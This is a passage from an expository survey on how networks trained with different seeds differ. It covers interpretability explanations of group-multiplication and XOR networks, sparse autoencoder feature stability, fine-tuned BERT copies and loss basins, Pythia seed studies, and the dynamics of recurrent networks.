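2. Calculate the idealized network's margin. In a ρ-set circuit, the right answer has the same lead for every pair of inputs, so one run is enough.
3. Calculate an upper limit on how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealized ones.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than this limit. The real network must answer all of them correctly.

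A wrong explanation cannot inflate the result, because it produces an idealized network unlike the real one. The limit in step 3 is then large, and the guarantee is poor.

The team trained 100 networks on S5. The ρ-set explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them, while the guarantee from the coset explanation was 0% for all 100. Computing the ρ-set guarantee took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every pair, but the 0.75 seconds doesn't include finding the explanation.

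The zero is only limited evidence against the coset account. Stander and colleagues had described when a neuron's inputs cancel but had said much less about the size of its other totals or its output weights, so Wu and colleagues had to assume the worst about both. They acknowledge that some of their assumptions may have been harsher than necessary. They also did not run a similar test of the irrep algorithm, which does not specify how the ReLUs multiply matrices. The test therefore strongly supports the ρ-set explanation where it succeeds, but it does not refute the other two. Both earlier teams had found real properties of the neurons, which appeared in all 100 networks.

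### The networks that did not fit

The guarantee was close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others. Wu and colleagues found that 45 of the 100 networks had at least one of two faults: the direction a varied from neuron to neuron, or the neurons for some pairs of corners were missing. These networks still answered almost every pair correctly, so measuring their accuracy would not have revealed the faults.

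It is unclear whether these networks have a different solution or a noisy version of the usual one. The networks with varying directions had higher losses and larger weights, and Wu and colleagues suspect that training had stopped at a poor local minimum, which suggests an inferior version of the same solution. But the directions still lay in a single plane, whereas random errors would probably have scattered them across all four dimensions. For the networks with missing pairs, Wu and colleagues speculate that the remaining neurons approximate the full sum, much as a few sample points can approximate an integral. If so, the algorithm differs from the usual one only when described in detail.

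The faults are also too common to dismiss as accidents. They affected 48% of the networks trained on permutations of four objects and 78% of those trained on the even permutations of five. The latter networks had 256 neurons instead of 128, but the extra neurons did not noticeably help. The faulty networks may belong to a second attractor, but nobody has yet explained them well enough to determine this.

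### How many explanations fit one network

The S5 dispute involved three explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations a single network allows under the field's usual standards. They borrowed the term "identifiable" from statistics, where a quantity is identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions together determine a unique value for it.

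Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". The team searched for explanations in two ways.

In their first search, Méloux and colleagues began by looking for perfect circuits, meaning those that still computed XOR correctly without the rest of the network. They then tried to label every neuron in each circuit with a logic gate, so that the labels fitted the activations and followed from the labels in the previous layer. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 valid sets of labels each, or 45,543 explanations in total.

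The second search started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could hold their intermediate results. It tested each group with activation patching, which swaps in activations from another input, and required the output to change exactly as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in a total of 159 places.

A simple neuron shows how so many labels can fit. Suppose its activation is the sum of the two inputs, which is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if we count any activation above 0 as "on", and AND if we count only 2. Both labels fit the activations, but each ignores a difference that later neurons may use. A stricter standard that required an explanation to account for every activation would reject both. Méloux and colleagues recommend moving toward such a standard, so their counts are partly a criticism of the existing ones. They doubt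 that preferring the simplest explanation would be enough, because doing so in their experiments still left more than one.

As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the count, up to about four gates. This gives some hope that the many tasks large models must fit into their weights also limit the count. But in a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

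Language models pose a similar problem. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked three small models two-step questions, such as one that leads from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. Copying the activations of 12 selected neurons from the first step usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer, in this example France. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full set changed the answer, two subsets with no shared neurons could each change it alone. A researcher who found only one of these subsets might have taken it for the mechanism.

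Different circuits can perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used an automatic method to extract 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models. They varied only how common the words in the prompts were. Circuits from the same model had different connections, but each worked about as well on words of other frequencies. Even repeating the extraction with equally common words gave different circuits. The team also trained small transformers that used separate components for two rules, and the same tests detected the difference. But researchers have to check each case, because *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) describes alternative circuits that were not functionally interchangeable.

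### One language model, different features

The same question arises for features. Individual neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Many researchers hoped the dictionary would list the features the model itself uses.

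Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random seeds, using the same activations from the same model in the same order. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other to maximize the overall similarity. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same counterpart whether they compared the directions that detect features or the directions that rebuild the activations, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

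By this measure, two autoencoders for Pythia-160M with about 32,000 features each shared 42% of their features. Two for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared 30%. Even among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

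The language model was identical in every comparison, so it caused none of this variety. Stability depended heavily on the type of autoencoder. An older design that penalizes total activation was more stable than the newer TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of features active. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. The amount of data also matters. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found that an autoencoder trained on a hundredth of the usual data reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the full version, but only 2% of its features closely matched the full version's.

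For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. Most features reappeared in nearly all the runs or in almost none. The unstable features contributed little to reconstructing the activations, but together they occupied much the same subspace in every run, so the autoencoders seemed to divide the same subspace into different features. Li and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about image classifiers in 2015.

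### What a comparison between networks requires

Suppose a team trains one autoencoder on each of two language models and finds that 42% of the features match. The mismatch could come from the method, because autoencoders trained on a single model, Pythia-160M, matched each other no better. The team would first have to run its method several times on each model, changing the seed, the examples and any arbitrary settings. Only disagreement beyond that found between runs on the same model would count as evidence that the two models differ.

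An unstable method is just as unreliable for showing that two networks are alike. The XOR network passed a strict test for two algorithms, so passing does not establish which algorithm a network uses. If a second network also passes for the first algorithm, the two may still work differently. This problem affects weak universality as much as its rivals, since "all these networks use the same algorithm" is also a claim about explanations.

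Some of the earlier evidence does not depend on such choices. Researchers find a network's frequencies or irreps with a fixed mathematical transformation, which gives the same result each time. Chughtai, Stander and Wu disagree about how the S5 networks use their irreps, but they agree that each neuron's weights concentrate on particular ones. The finding that the seed affects which irreps a network learns therefore does not depend on which explanation is right. The claim that the networks share an algorithm is now better supported for the 45 networks with good guarantees, but still unproven for most of the others.

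When a method gives no stable answer, a reader can still rely on results that do not require choosing between explanations. One such result is a difference in how two networks respond to the same intervention. For example, Zhong and colleagues' two networks made different mistakes after circle isolation, whatever we call their algorithms. Another is whatever the rival explanations have in common. In all but the smallest of the models that Makou and colleagues studied, the connections that recurred in most circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. An explanation that is not unique can also help predict or control a network, which Méloux and colleagues suggest may be enough for some purposes, but we cannot use it to count the different algorithms that a set of networks has learned.

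## Fine-tuned language models that differ only in their seed

Researchers can test a modular-addition network on every possible input, but they can't do this with a language model. Two language models with the same test score may disagree about sentences outside the test, even if the models differ only in their seed.

### One hundred copies of BERT

Preparing a language model for a particular task usually takes two stages. Pretraining on a large body of text gives the model general knowledge of the language. Fine-tuning then adjusts the pretrained weights on a smaller set of labeled examples.

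Google released BERT in 2018, and it became a common starting point for fine-tuning. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned it 100 times on the same data, always from the same pretrained weights. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier that converts BERT's output into a label.

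The task was natural language inference. The model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "Finally she turned back to him" entails "She turned to him". The training examples came from MNLI, a large collection of such pairs from many kinds of text.

On 9,815 new pairs from the same collection, the 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, a gap of about 118 pairs. They also tended to make the same mistakes. Two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average, and all 100 were right about 6,526 pairs and wrong about another 526. On these pairs, the seed seems to have made little difference.

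But a model can get many MNLI pairs right by answering "entailment" whenever the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis. This shortcut fails when the premise is "The doctor visited the lawyer" and the hypothesis is "The lawyer visited the doctor", because the two sentences have the same words but the second does not follow from the first. A model needs only a rudimentary grasp of subjects and objects to get this pair right.

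McCoy and colleagues therefore also tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs built to expose this shortcut and two others. In half of the pairs the shortcut gives the right answer, and in the other half it gives the wrong one. HANS merges "contradiction" and "neither" into a single label, so guessing would score 50%. The copies' accuracy varied much more here:

| Sentence pairs | Lowest copy | Highest copy | Average |
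|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNLI pairs | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| Word overlap, shortcut gives the right answer | 93% | 98% | 96% |
| Word overlap, shortcut gives the wrong answer | 5% | 55% | 28% |

The last row combines five types of sentence, and the copies varied more on some than on others. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on subject-object swaps like the one with the doctor and the lawyer, and from 4% to 76% on pairs such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" and "The doctors saw the manager". No copy got more than 4% of the passive sentences right.

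An average of 28% is well below what guessing would score, and even the best copy was only slightly above that level. So all the copies relied on the shortcut, though to very different degrees, rather than some learning English grammar and others learning the shortcut.

The copies that scored higher where the shortcut fails must have used some information besides word overlap, such as word order, rather than just answering "non-entailment" more readily. A copy that used only word overlap would give that answer equally often in both halves of the test, so if it scored 55% where the shortcut fails, it would score about 45% where the shortcut works. Every copy scored at least 93% on that half.

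McCoy and colleagues suggested that the loss surface has many equally attractive low points, so the seed determines which one the model reaches. They did not examine the surface.

### Straight lines between models

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, tested this idea on the same 100 copies. A copy is a long list of weights, so it is possible to blend two copies, A and B, weight by weight:

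blend = α × A + (1 − α) × B

As α goes from 0 to 1, the blend moves in a straight line from B to A. At α = 0.5, every weight is the average of the two originals. Juneja and colleagues computed blends at steps of 0.1 and, without further training, measured the loss of each on 512 ordinary MNLI pairs. Two copies have linear mode connectivity if the loss stays low along the whole line, and a rise in between is called a barrier. For example, if both copies have a loss of 0.4 and the halfway blend has a loss of 0.6, the barrier is at least 0.2 high.

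Blending two networks that started from different random weights would usually ruin them, because their neurons would be in different orders. The BERT copies all started from the same pretrained weights, so each neuron should still correspond to the one in the same position in the other copies. Juneja and colleagues checked this with a method that searches for the best reordering, and the method left every neuron in place. Differences in neuron order therefore probably don't explain the barriers they found, although the method could have missed a better arrangement.

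Juneja and colleagues compared the five BERT copies that did best on the word-overlap sentences with the five that did worst. Copies within each group were well connected, but barriers in the loss surface separated the two groups. Earlier work on image classifiers had suggested instead that all fine-tuning runs from one pretrained network end up in a single basin, a region of the loss surface with no barriers inside it.

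The team then measured the highest barrier on any stretch of the line between each pair of copies, and sorted all 100 copies into clusters by this measure. This produced one basin with 88 copies and another with 12. Although the sorting used only ordinary sentences, the basins also differed in accuracy on sentences where the shortcut fails. The average was 30.1% in the large basin and 9.6% in the small one, where the best copy reached only about 16%.

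Copies in the small basin, however, tended to do better on a different trap, where the premise contains a complete clause but does not assert it. For example, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept". A model makes this mistake only if it recognizes "the artist slept" as a unit of the sentence. Juneja and colleagues concluded that copies in the large basin are sensitive to sentence structure and use shortcuts based on it, while those in the small basin treat a sentence as an unordered bag of words.

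Basin membership accounts for only about 30% of the variance between copies in accuracy on the word-overlap sentences, as estimated from the published averages and spreads. Most of the rest is variation inside the large basin, where copies differed a lot even with no substantial barriers between them.

The copies in the small basin were also slightly worse at the ordinary task, averaging 83.9% compared with 84.4% in the large basin. That difference is 2.5 times the standard deviation within the large basin, so the small basin could simply contain the weaker models. Juneja and colleagues reply that the two basins' scores overlap less on the word-overlap sentences than on ordinary ones. This is a reasonable answer for MNLI, but it doesn't work for the 100 copies they fine-tuned to recognize paraphrased questions, where the ordinary test separated the two basins more clearly than the special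 one did. On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, 47 of 48 copies shared a basin, and the remaining copy did better than the others on sentences from unfamiliar sources.

Juneja and colleagues also found curved paths between the basins along which the ordinary loss barely changed, so the barriers block only the straight route. The basins still behave like attractors, and training seldom crossed from one to the other. In the paraphrase task, some copies near the boundary drifted into the larger basin late in training, but copies near the middle of either basin moved closer to its center.

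The start of fine-tuning seems to strongly influence which cluster a copy reaches. When the team trained the small classifier alone before adjusting the rest of BERT, the barriers shrank and the clear division into clusters disappeared. With BERT's weights frozen, the classifier has one best solution that every run should approach, so all the runs begin the main stage of fine-tuning from nearly the same place.

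### Where the copies differ inside

To find which layers differ, *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) compared the ten copies that did best on the word-overlap sentences with the ten that did worst. It used stitching, which runs a sentence through the early layers of one copy and passes the result to the remaining layers of another. If the combined network still classifies well, the later layers of the second copy can use what the early layers of the first produce.

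Stitching at early layers barely reduced accuracy, whichever two copies the team combined. When more than three quarters of the layers came from the first copy, leaving only the last two or so of a 12-layer model to the second, accuracy fell significantly if one copy came from the good group and the other from the bad group. It hardly fell if both came from the same group.

Stitching would also fail if both copies had the same features but stored them in different directions. Brown and colleagues therefore used a second measure, centered kernel alignment, which compares how two layers arrange the same set of sentences and is unaffected by a rotation of the directions. With this measure, too, the difference between the groups appeared in the later layers. Both measurements used only ordinary MNLI sentences, so the copies showed internal differences even on the kind of text where their scores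 were nearly equal.

Brown and colleagues concluded that all the copies build generally useful features in their early layers and diverge only in the final ones. Every copy inherited the same features from pretraining, so a copy that treats the doctor and lawyer sentences as equivalent may well contain information about subjects and objects that doesn't affect its answer. The seed would then change which features a copy uses, not which ones it has. That is a weaker kind of divergence than in the networks that multiply permutations, where the seed affected which irreps a network learned at all.

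This reading is plausible but unproven. Stitching and kernel alignment compare whole layers, and none of these studies identified individual features. Fine-tuning adjusts all of BERT's weights, so it could also have created new features in the later layers of some copies. McCoy and colleagues expected the copies to vary even more if pretraining were also repeated with different seeds.

### Equal scores, different functions

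Premise 2 of the argument from divergence is that some equally good networks do not share their features. The BERT copies are equally good only by the ordinary test. They give different answers on sentences like those about the doctor and the lawyer, so they compute different functions and must differ somewhere inside. A defender of universality can accept this and still hold that features are universal. The modular-addition networks are a harder case for universality because they agree on every possible input.

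The BERT result does show that the training data did not determine which function the copies learned. Whether this counts against Premise 1 depends on what "the task" means. If the task is to label MNLI pairs, it clearly allows more than one solution. If the task is to judge what follows from an English sentence, no copy came close to mastering it, and a realist can dismiss the shortcuts as errors that better models would not make.

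Jordan (2023), *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets and Distributions*, helps explain why an ordinary test is poor at revealing such differences. Jordan trained 60,000 image classifiers with identical settings and different seeds. Their test scores had a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points, but this variation was nearly all luck, because errors on different images were almost independent. For example, 36.2% of the classifiers recognized one image and 60.7% recognized another. If the two were independent, 21.97% would be expected to recognize both, and 21.83% did.

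Independent errors make scores vary even if every classifier is equally good, just as fair coins do not all land heads equally often. In Jordan's experiment, such errors alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.145 points, compared with the observed 0.149. Subtracting one variance from the other leaves a standard deviation of only about 0.03 points for real differences in quality. The classifiers made different mistakes, but they were practically equal in quality on photographs like those in the training set.

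The differences were larger when the test images came from a different source than the training images. Jordan trained another 1,000 classifiers on ImageNet photographs and estimated the real differences between them in the same way. The standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on sketches. BERT shows the same pattern on HANS, with far larger differences. Jordan did not know why variation appears when the data shifts.

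Models with similar scores can also disagree on individual questions in the ordinary test. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. On one set of yes-or-no questions, the five copies averaged 85% with a standard deviation of only 0.24 points, but any two of them gave opposite answers to about 5% of the questions.

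### How the data decides between two rules

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, used a small artificial version of English, which let them control how strongly the training data favored the shortcut, as nobody had done in MNLI. They trained their transformers from scratch, so the models had no pretrained features in common.

The main task was to turn a statement into a question by moving a verb such as "does" to the front. "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model can do this by moving the first auxiliary verb in the sentence, or by moving the auxiliary that belongs to the main clause. The two rules give the same answer for every question in the training data. They give different answers for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move":

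- **First auxiliary:** "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"
- **Main auxiliary:** "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

Only the main-auxiliary rule is correct for English. On a test of such sentences, a model scores 100% if it follows that rule and 0% if it follows the other.

The training data also contained statements that the models only had to copy, which Qin and colleagues used to favor one rule or the other. Some of these statements are center-embedded, meaning that a clause separates the subject from its verb, as "who doesn't sing" does above. In others, every extra clause comes at the end.

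Each model answered all new questions of the familiar kind correctly, whatever statements it had copied. But the statements affected which rule the models followed on sentences that distinguish the rules. None of the 50 seeds learned the main-auxiliary rule when the data contained no center-embedded statements, while the models strongly favored it when all the statements were center-embedded.

With mixtures of the two kinds of statement, the outcome depended on the seed. Some runs settled on the main-auxiliary rule and scored 100% on the distinguishing sentences, while others settled on the first-auxiliary rule and scored 0%. The remaining runs never settled on either rule, and their accuracy on these sentences rose and fell throughout training, even though their accuracy on familiar questions stayed perfect.

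Qin and colleagues also tested the effect of sentence variety by changing only the number of different grammatical structures in a set of 50,000 center-embedded statements. With fewer than five structures, the models handled the structures they had seen but did not generalize to new ones. With at least 50, they reliably learned the main-auxiliary rule. Between about five and 20, training was unstable and results varied across seeds.

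These results suggest a more careful version of Premise 1. Data can determine which rule a model learns, but only if it clearly favors one rule and is varied enough to make memorizing impractical. Otherwise, the seed also influences what the model learns. The experiment is a clearer example of divergence than BERT because the models that settled on a rule applied it consistently, and both rules fit the training questions perfectly. However, it only shows a difference in behavior. Qin and colleagues did not examine the models' circuits, so two models that both scored 100% could have applied the same rule in different ways.

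### Repeating the pretraining

Fine-tuning studies do not show how much models would differ if the pretraining also varied. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extends the Pythia models to ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (adjustable numbers). The seed changes both the starting weights and how the training text is shuffled and divided.

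Pretraining was mostly stable. Models of the same size improved at about the same points in training and finished with similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests. The only outliers were two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters, which had loss spikes during training and scored lower.

These models, too, were more alike in their scores than in their answers to individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on the answers with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was about 0.5 at the end of training. If two models each chose each of four options equally often, they would agree on 25% of the questions by chance, and a kappa of 0.5 would mean that they agreed on 62.5%.

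The team also reports that the models' internal representations were similar across seeds, but the evidence is indirect. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to read seven kinds of linguistic information from the activations, such as parts of speech and sentiment. The probes worked about equally well for every seed, which shows that the models held similar amounts of this information. The team compared directions only between successive stages of training, not between seeds, so the results don't show whether the models stored the information as the same features.

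Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, looked more closely at the predictions of the same models. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Fehlauer and colleagues compared these probabilities between five seeds using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models assign identical probabilities and grows as they differ. They found four phases:

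1. Up to about step 16, all the models give every token nearly the same probability, so they are alike for a trivial reason.
2. Until about step 256, they become more alike as they learn how common each token is.
3. Until about step 2,000, they grow sharply apart as they begin to use the context.
4. After that, they slowly become more alike again.

The third phase is surprising because the models' loss falls throughout it. They all get better at predicting text, but in different ways.

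How closely the models' predictions converged again depended on the kind of word. They ended up close for common words and function words such as "the", but further apart for rare words than at the start of training.

### Whether larger models vary less

In the last phase, the larger Pythia models converged faster, while the smallest ended up about as far apart as they had begun. This is probably the best evidence that variation between seeds shrinks with size, and it counts against a strong reading of the BERT result. But it concerns only outputs, and Fehlauer and colleagues point out that models that fitted the training distribution perfectly would all make the same predictions. Better models should therefore make more similar predictions, whether or not they have the same features.

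In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) examined how abilities vary across seeds. Pretraining a large model many times would take too much compute, so they took two pretrained Qwen2.5 models, reset the weights of the final attention layer and the output layer to random values, and resumed training. They did this 80 times for each model. The training data was 90% news text and 10% questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%.

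Copies of the smaller model (0.5 billion parameters) fell into two clusters. Some scored near 0% because they did not answer in the required format, and the others scored 25% or more. All copies of the larger model (1.5 billion parameters) scored around 25% or higher. The comparison was not entirely fair, because the larger model went through the data five times and the smaller one only twice. Greater size seems to have reduced the amount of data needed for a consistent result, but the larger model still split into clusters when the share of exam questions was lower.

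The clusters also appeared in the loss on the exam questions, so they were not an artifact of scoring answers as right or wrong. But the copies' general training losses formed a single smooth peak, so comparing the copies only by how well they predicted text would not have revealed the two groups.

Size had the opposite effect when Zhao and colleagues repeated the unicorn task with 80 seeds and data that mostly favored the main-auxiliary rule. The three-layer models all clustered around 70%, so they followed neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, and some scored 0%. The larger models had enough capacity to apply a rule consistently, which made the differences between seeds more extreme.

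Zhao and colleagues also trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. With 200 seeds at each model size, they could estimate the chance that a run would learn to add the longer numbers. Beyond a minimum size, some runs succeeded and others failed, and the share of successes rose gradually as the models grew. A researcher who trained only one model of each size might mistake this gradual rise for a sudden jump in ability.

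Studies of BERT and its successors give mixed evidence. Juneja and colleagues found no clear clusters among copies of RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer. These copies also handled the word-overlap sentences better, but the barriers between them were about as high as those between the BERT copies. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. The estimated real variation in accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. Jordan attributes the difference to unstable training of the larger model, so many of its low scores are probably failed runs rather than alternative solutions. The two outliers among the largest Pythia models may have a similar explanation.

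Larger models therefore seem to vary less where the data clearly supports one answer and training goes smoothly. There is no good evidence that size makes models agree on one rule when the data supports two. All of these experiments used models far smaller than those most people use today. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a 2024 project that pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter models with different seeds, but its checkpoints were not public. Zhao and colleagues cite the same project as evidence that performance outside the training distribution can still vary substantially between runs of larger models.

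## Recurrent networks and learning rules: what changes the number of solutions

Most of the fine-tuning studies changed only the seed. Other researchers change the training conditions, one at a time, and measure how much the resulting networks differ. Much of this work comes from neuroscience, where researchers train recurrent networks on tasks from animal experiments and compare the networks with brain recordings. What they can learn from a match depends on how many solutions the task allows.

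### States that store information

At each step, a recurrent neural network (RNN) computes a new state, the list of its neurons' activations, from the previous state and the current input:

h<sub>t</sub> = F(h<sub>t−1</sub>, x<sub>t</sub>)

A fixed point is a state that F leaves unchanged while the input is constant. It is stable if the network returns to it after any small push, and unstable otherwise.

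A single neuron shows how fixed points can store information. Suppose its update is h<sub>t</sub> = tanh(2h<sub>t−1</sub> + 3x<sub>t</sub>), where tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. Without input, the neuron has stable fixed points at about 0.96 and −0.96 and an unstable one at 0. If its state is −0.96 and it receives a single input of 1, the state becomes 0.80, then 0.92, 0.95 and finally 0.96, where it stays. The neuron therefore stores the sign of its last input.

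Three such neurons side by side store three signs. They have eight stable fixed points, arranged like the corners of a cube, and 19 unstable ones at the midpoints of the edges, the centers of the faces and the center of the cube. Other tasks need other structures. A line attractor is a row of fixed points, and the state can rest anywhere along it, so it can hold a running total. A limit cycle is a closed loop that the state keeps going around, so it can produce a rhythm.

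### Shared fixed points, different geometry

*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) trained RNNs on three tasks. In the flip-flop task, the network stores the last sign it received on each of three channels. In the second task, it produces a sine wave of a requested frequency. In the third, it adds up whichever of two noisy signals a cue selects and ignores the other. Combining four architectures, two activation functions, three sizes and four penalties on large weights gave 96 configurations, each trained with 30 seeds, or 2,880 networks per task.

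They compared the networks' geometry by finding the linear combinations of two networks' activations that correlate most strongly. They compared the fixed points separately. In the flip-flop networks, they started each network 100 times from close to each fixed point and recorded where it ended up. This gave them a map of the fixed points and the routes between them that doesn't depend on the exact shape of the cube.

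The geometry differed systematically, and networks clustered by architecture and activation function in all three tasks. The fixed points varied far less. Flip-flop networks of every architecture had eight stable fixed points, and unstable fixed points directed the state between them. Sine-wave networks had one slightly unstable fixed point for each frequency, and the state circled around it. Networks that added up a signal had approximate line attractors.

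In the adding task, the geometric comparison sometimes rated a trained network as more similar to an untrained one than to a trained network with the other activation function. Some of the geometric differences between networks therefore reflect the choice of components more than what the networks learned.

The evidence for shared fixed points also has gaps. The flip-flop maps can be compared only between networks with the same number of fixed points, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded the fewer than 10% of networks that had an unusual number. Any networks that used a different method were probably among those discarded. In the adding task, even the fixed-point structure clustered by activation function. The simplest architecture stored its running total along one direction, while the more complex ones spread it over several.

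### Does the task require fixed points?

The shared fixed points could come from the task or from the way researchers train networks. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) first trained 40 ordinary networks on the adding task, with ten seeds at each of four scales of starting weights. All of them learned the familiar line attractors. They then trained another network on the same task, but penalized it if a linear formula could predict an ordinary network's activity from the new network's activity.

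The penalized network solved the task without a line attractor, using oscillating activity to keep track of the total. Penalized networks also solved the flip-flop task without stable fixed points for the stored signs. Some of these alternatives did better than ordinary networks in difficult or unfamiliar conditions. The tasks therefore do not require the shared structure, although ordinary training strongly favors it.

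A later study suggests why. In *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2026) analyze a task in which a network receives a number and has to output it after a delay τ. What it outputs at other times does not matter. Because their main model is linear, they can calculate which solutions are best by different standards:

- **Small weights.** The best network holds the number in a single direction. For delays of at least one time unit, the number hardly fades, so the network has something close to a line attractor.
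- **Little activity.** The best networks pass a weak signal through a chain of directions that amplifies it just before the output is due. With N neurons, the total activity cannot fall below τ/N, and a suitable chain comes within a constant factor of that limit.
- **Resistance to noise.** The networks with the least activity are the most sensitive to noise, because the chain amplifies that too.

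All these networks solve the task. Standard training from small starting weights leads to the first kind, so the agreement among thousands of RNNs may reflect training as much as the task. This weakens convergence as evidence for natural kinds and counts against Premise 1, the claim that the task or the world determines which features a network learns.

Ordinary training does not always lead networks to the same solution. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) describes several tasks on which networks with identical settings reached qualitatively different solutions, though these fell into a handful of types. In *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023), some networks encoded numbers in the timing of an oscillation and others did not. *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025)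 reports that networks trained to respond after a delay used either a region of very slow change or a limit cycle, depending partly on the learning rate. Adding a period after the response also changed the mechanism.

### Variation in weights, dynamics and behavior

In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) measured how such conditions affect the variation between seeds. They trained 3,400 RNNs, with 50 seeds for each condition, on four tasks: the flip-flop task, the sine-wave task, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, and tracking position from speed and direction. Training stopped shortly after a network reached a preset error, so networks in the same condition had similar final losses.

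The team compared the networks at three levels:

- **Weights:** the distance between two networks' recurrent weights after finding the best reordering of their neurons.
- **Dynamics:** the difference between two linear rules, each fitted to predict how one network's state changes over time. The comparison ignores rotations of the state.
- **Behavior:** how much the networks' errors vary on new inputs, with sequences or delays twice as long as in training.

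They then varied four factors. They made tasks more complex by adding channels, and in the pulse task also by lengthening the delay or requiring a second output. Feature learning is the extent to which training changes a network's internal features instead of relying on the random ones it started with. The other two factors were the number of neurons and regularization, which here means a penalty that favors simpler or sparser weights. The factors did not all move the three levels in the same direction:

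| Factor increased | Variation in weights | Variation in dynamics | Variation in behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | Up | Down | Down |
| Feature learning | Up | Down | Up |
| Network size | Down | Down | Down |
| Regularization | Down | Down | Down |

The first row supports Cao and Yamins's Contravariance Principle, the idea that harder tasks leave fewer possible solutions, but only for dynamics and behavior, since the weights became more varied on harder tasks. Huang and colleagues suggest that harder tasks force networks to learn more new features, which moves their weights further from their different starting points. The weights did move further on harder tasks, and directly strengthening feature learning also made the weights more varied and the dynamics more alike.

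Feature learning made the networks' behavior more varied even as their dynamics converged. In three of the four tasks the average error on longer inputs also rose, so the networks may have fitted the training conditions too closely. The behavioral measure is fairly crude, since two networks with the same error can still give different outputs.

The finding that larger RNNs are more alike does not hold under all conditions. The team used a special scaling of the weights and learning rate to keep feature learning roughly constant as networks grew. With ordinary scaling, wider networks often learn fewer new features, which can make their dynamics more varied.

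None of the three levels measures features directly. The closest measure, reported in an appendix, compares the directions that the networks' activations occupy, and the four factors had no consistent effect on it. The finding that harder tasks make networks' dynamics more alike therefore does not show that harder tasks also make their features more alike.

The averages also don't show how many distinct solutions the networks found. If 50 networks form two equal, tight clusters one unit apart, the average distance between pairs is 0.51 units, and a single loose cluster can have the same average. So separate basins like those among the BERT copies could go unnoticed. Huang and colleagues leave tasks with several qualitatively different solutions to future work.

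### The same computation in more or fewer neurons

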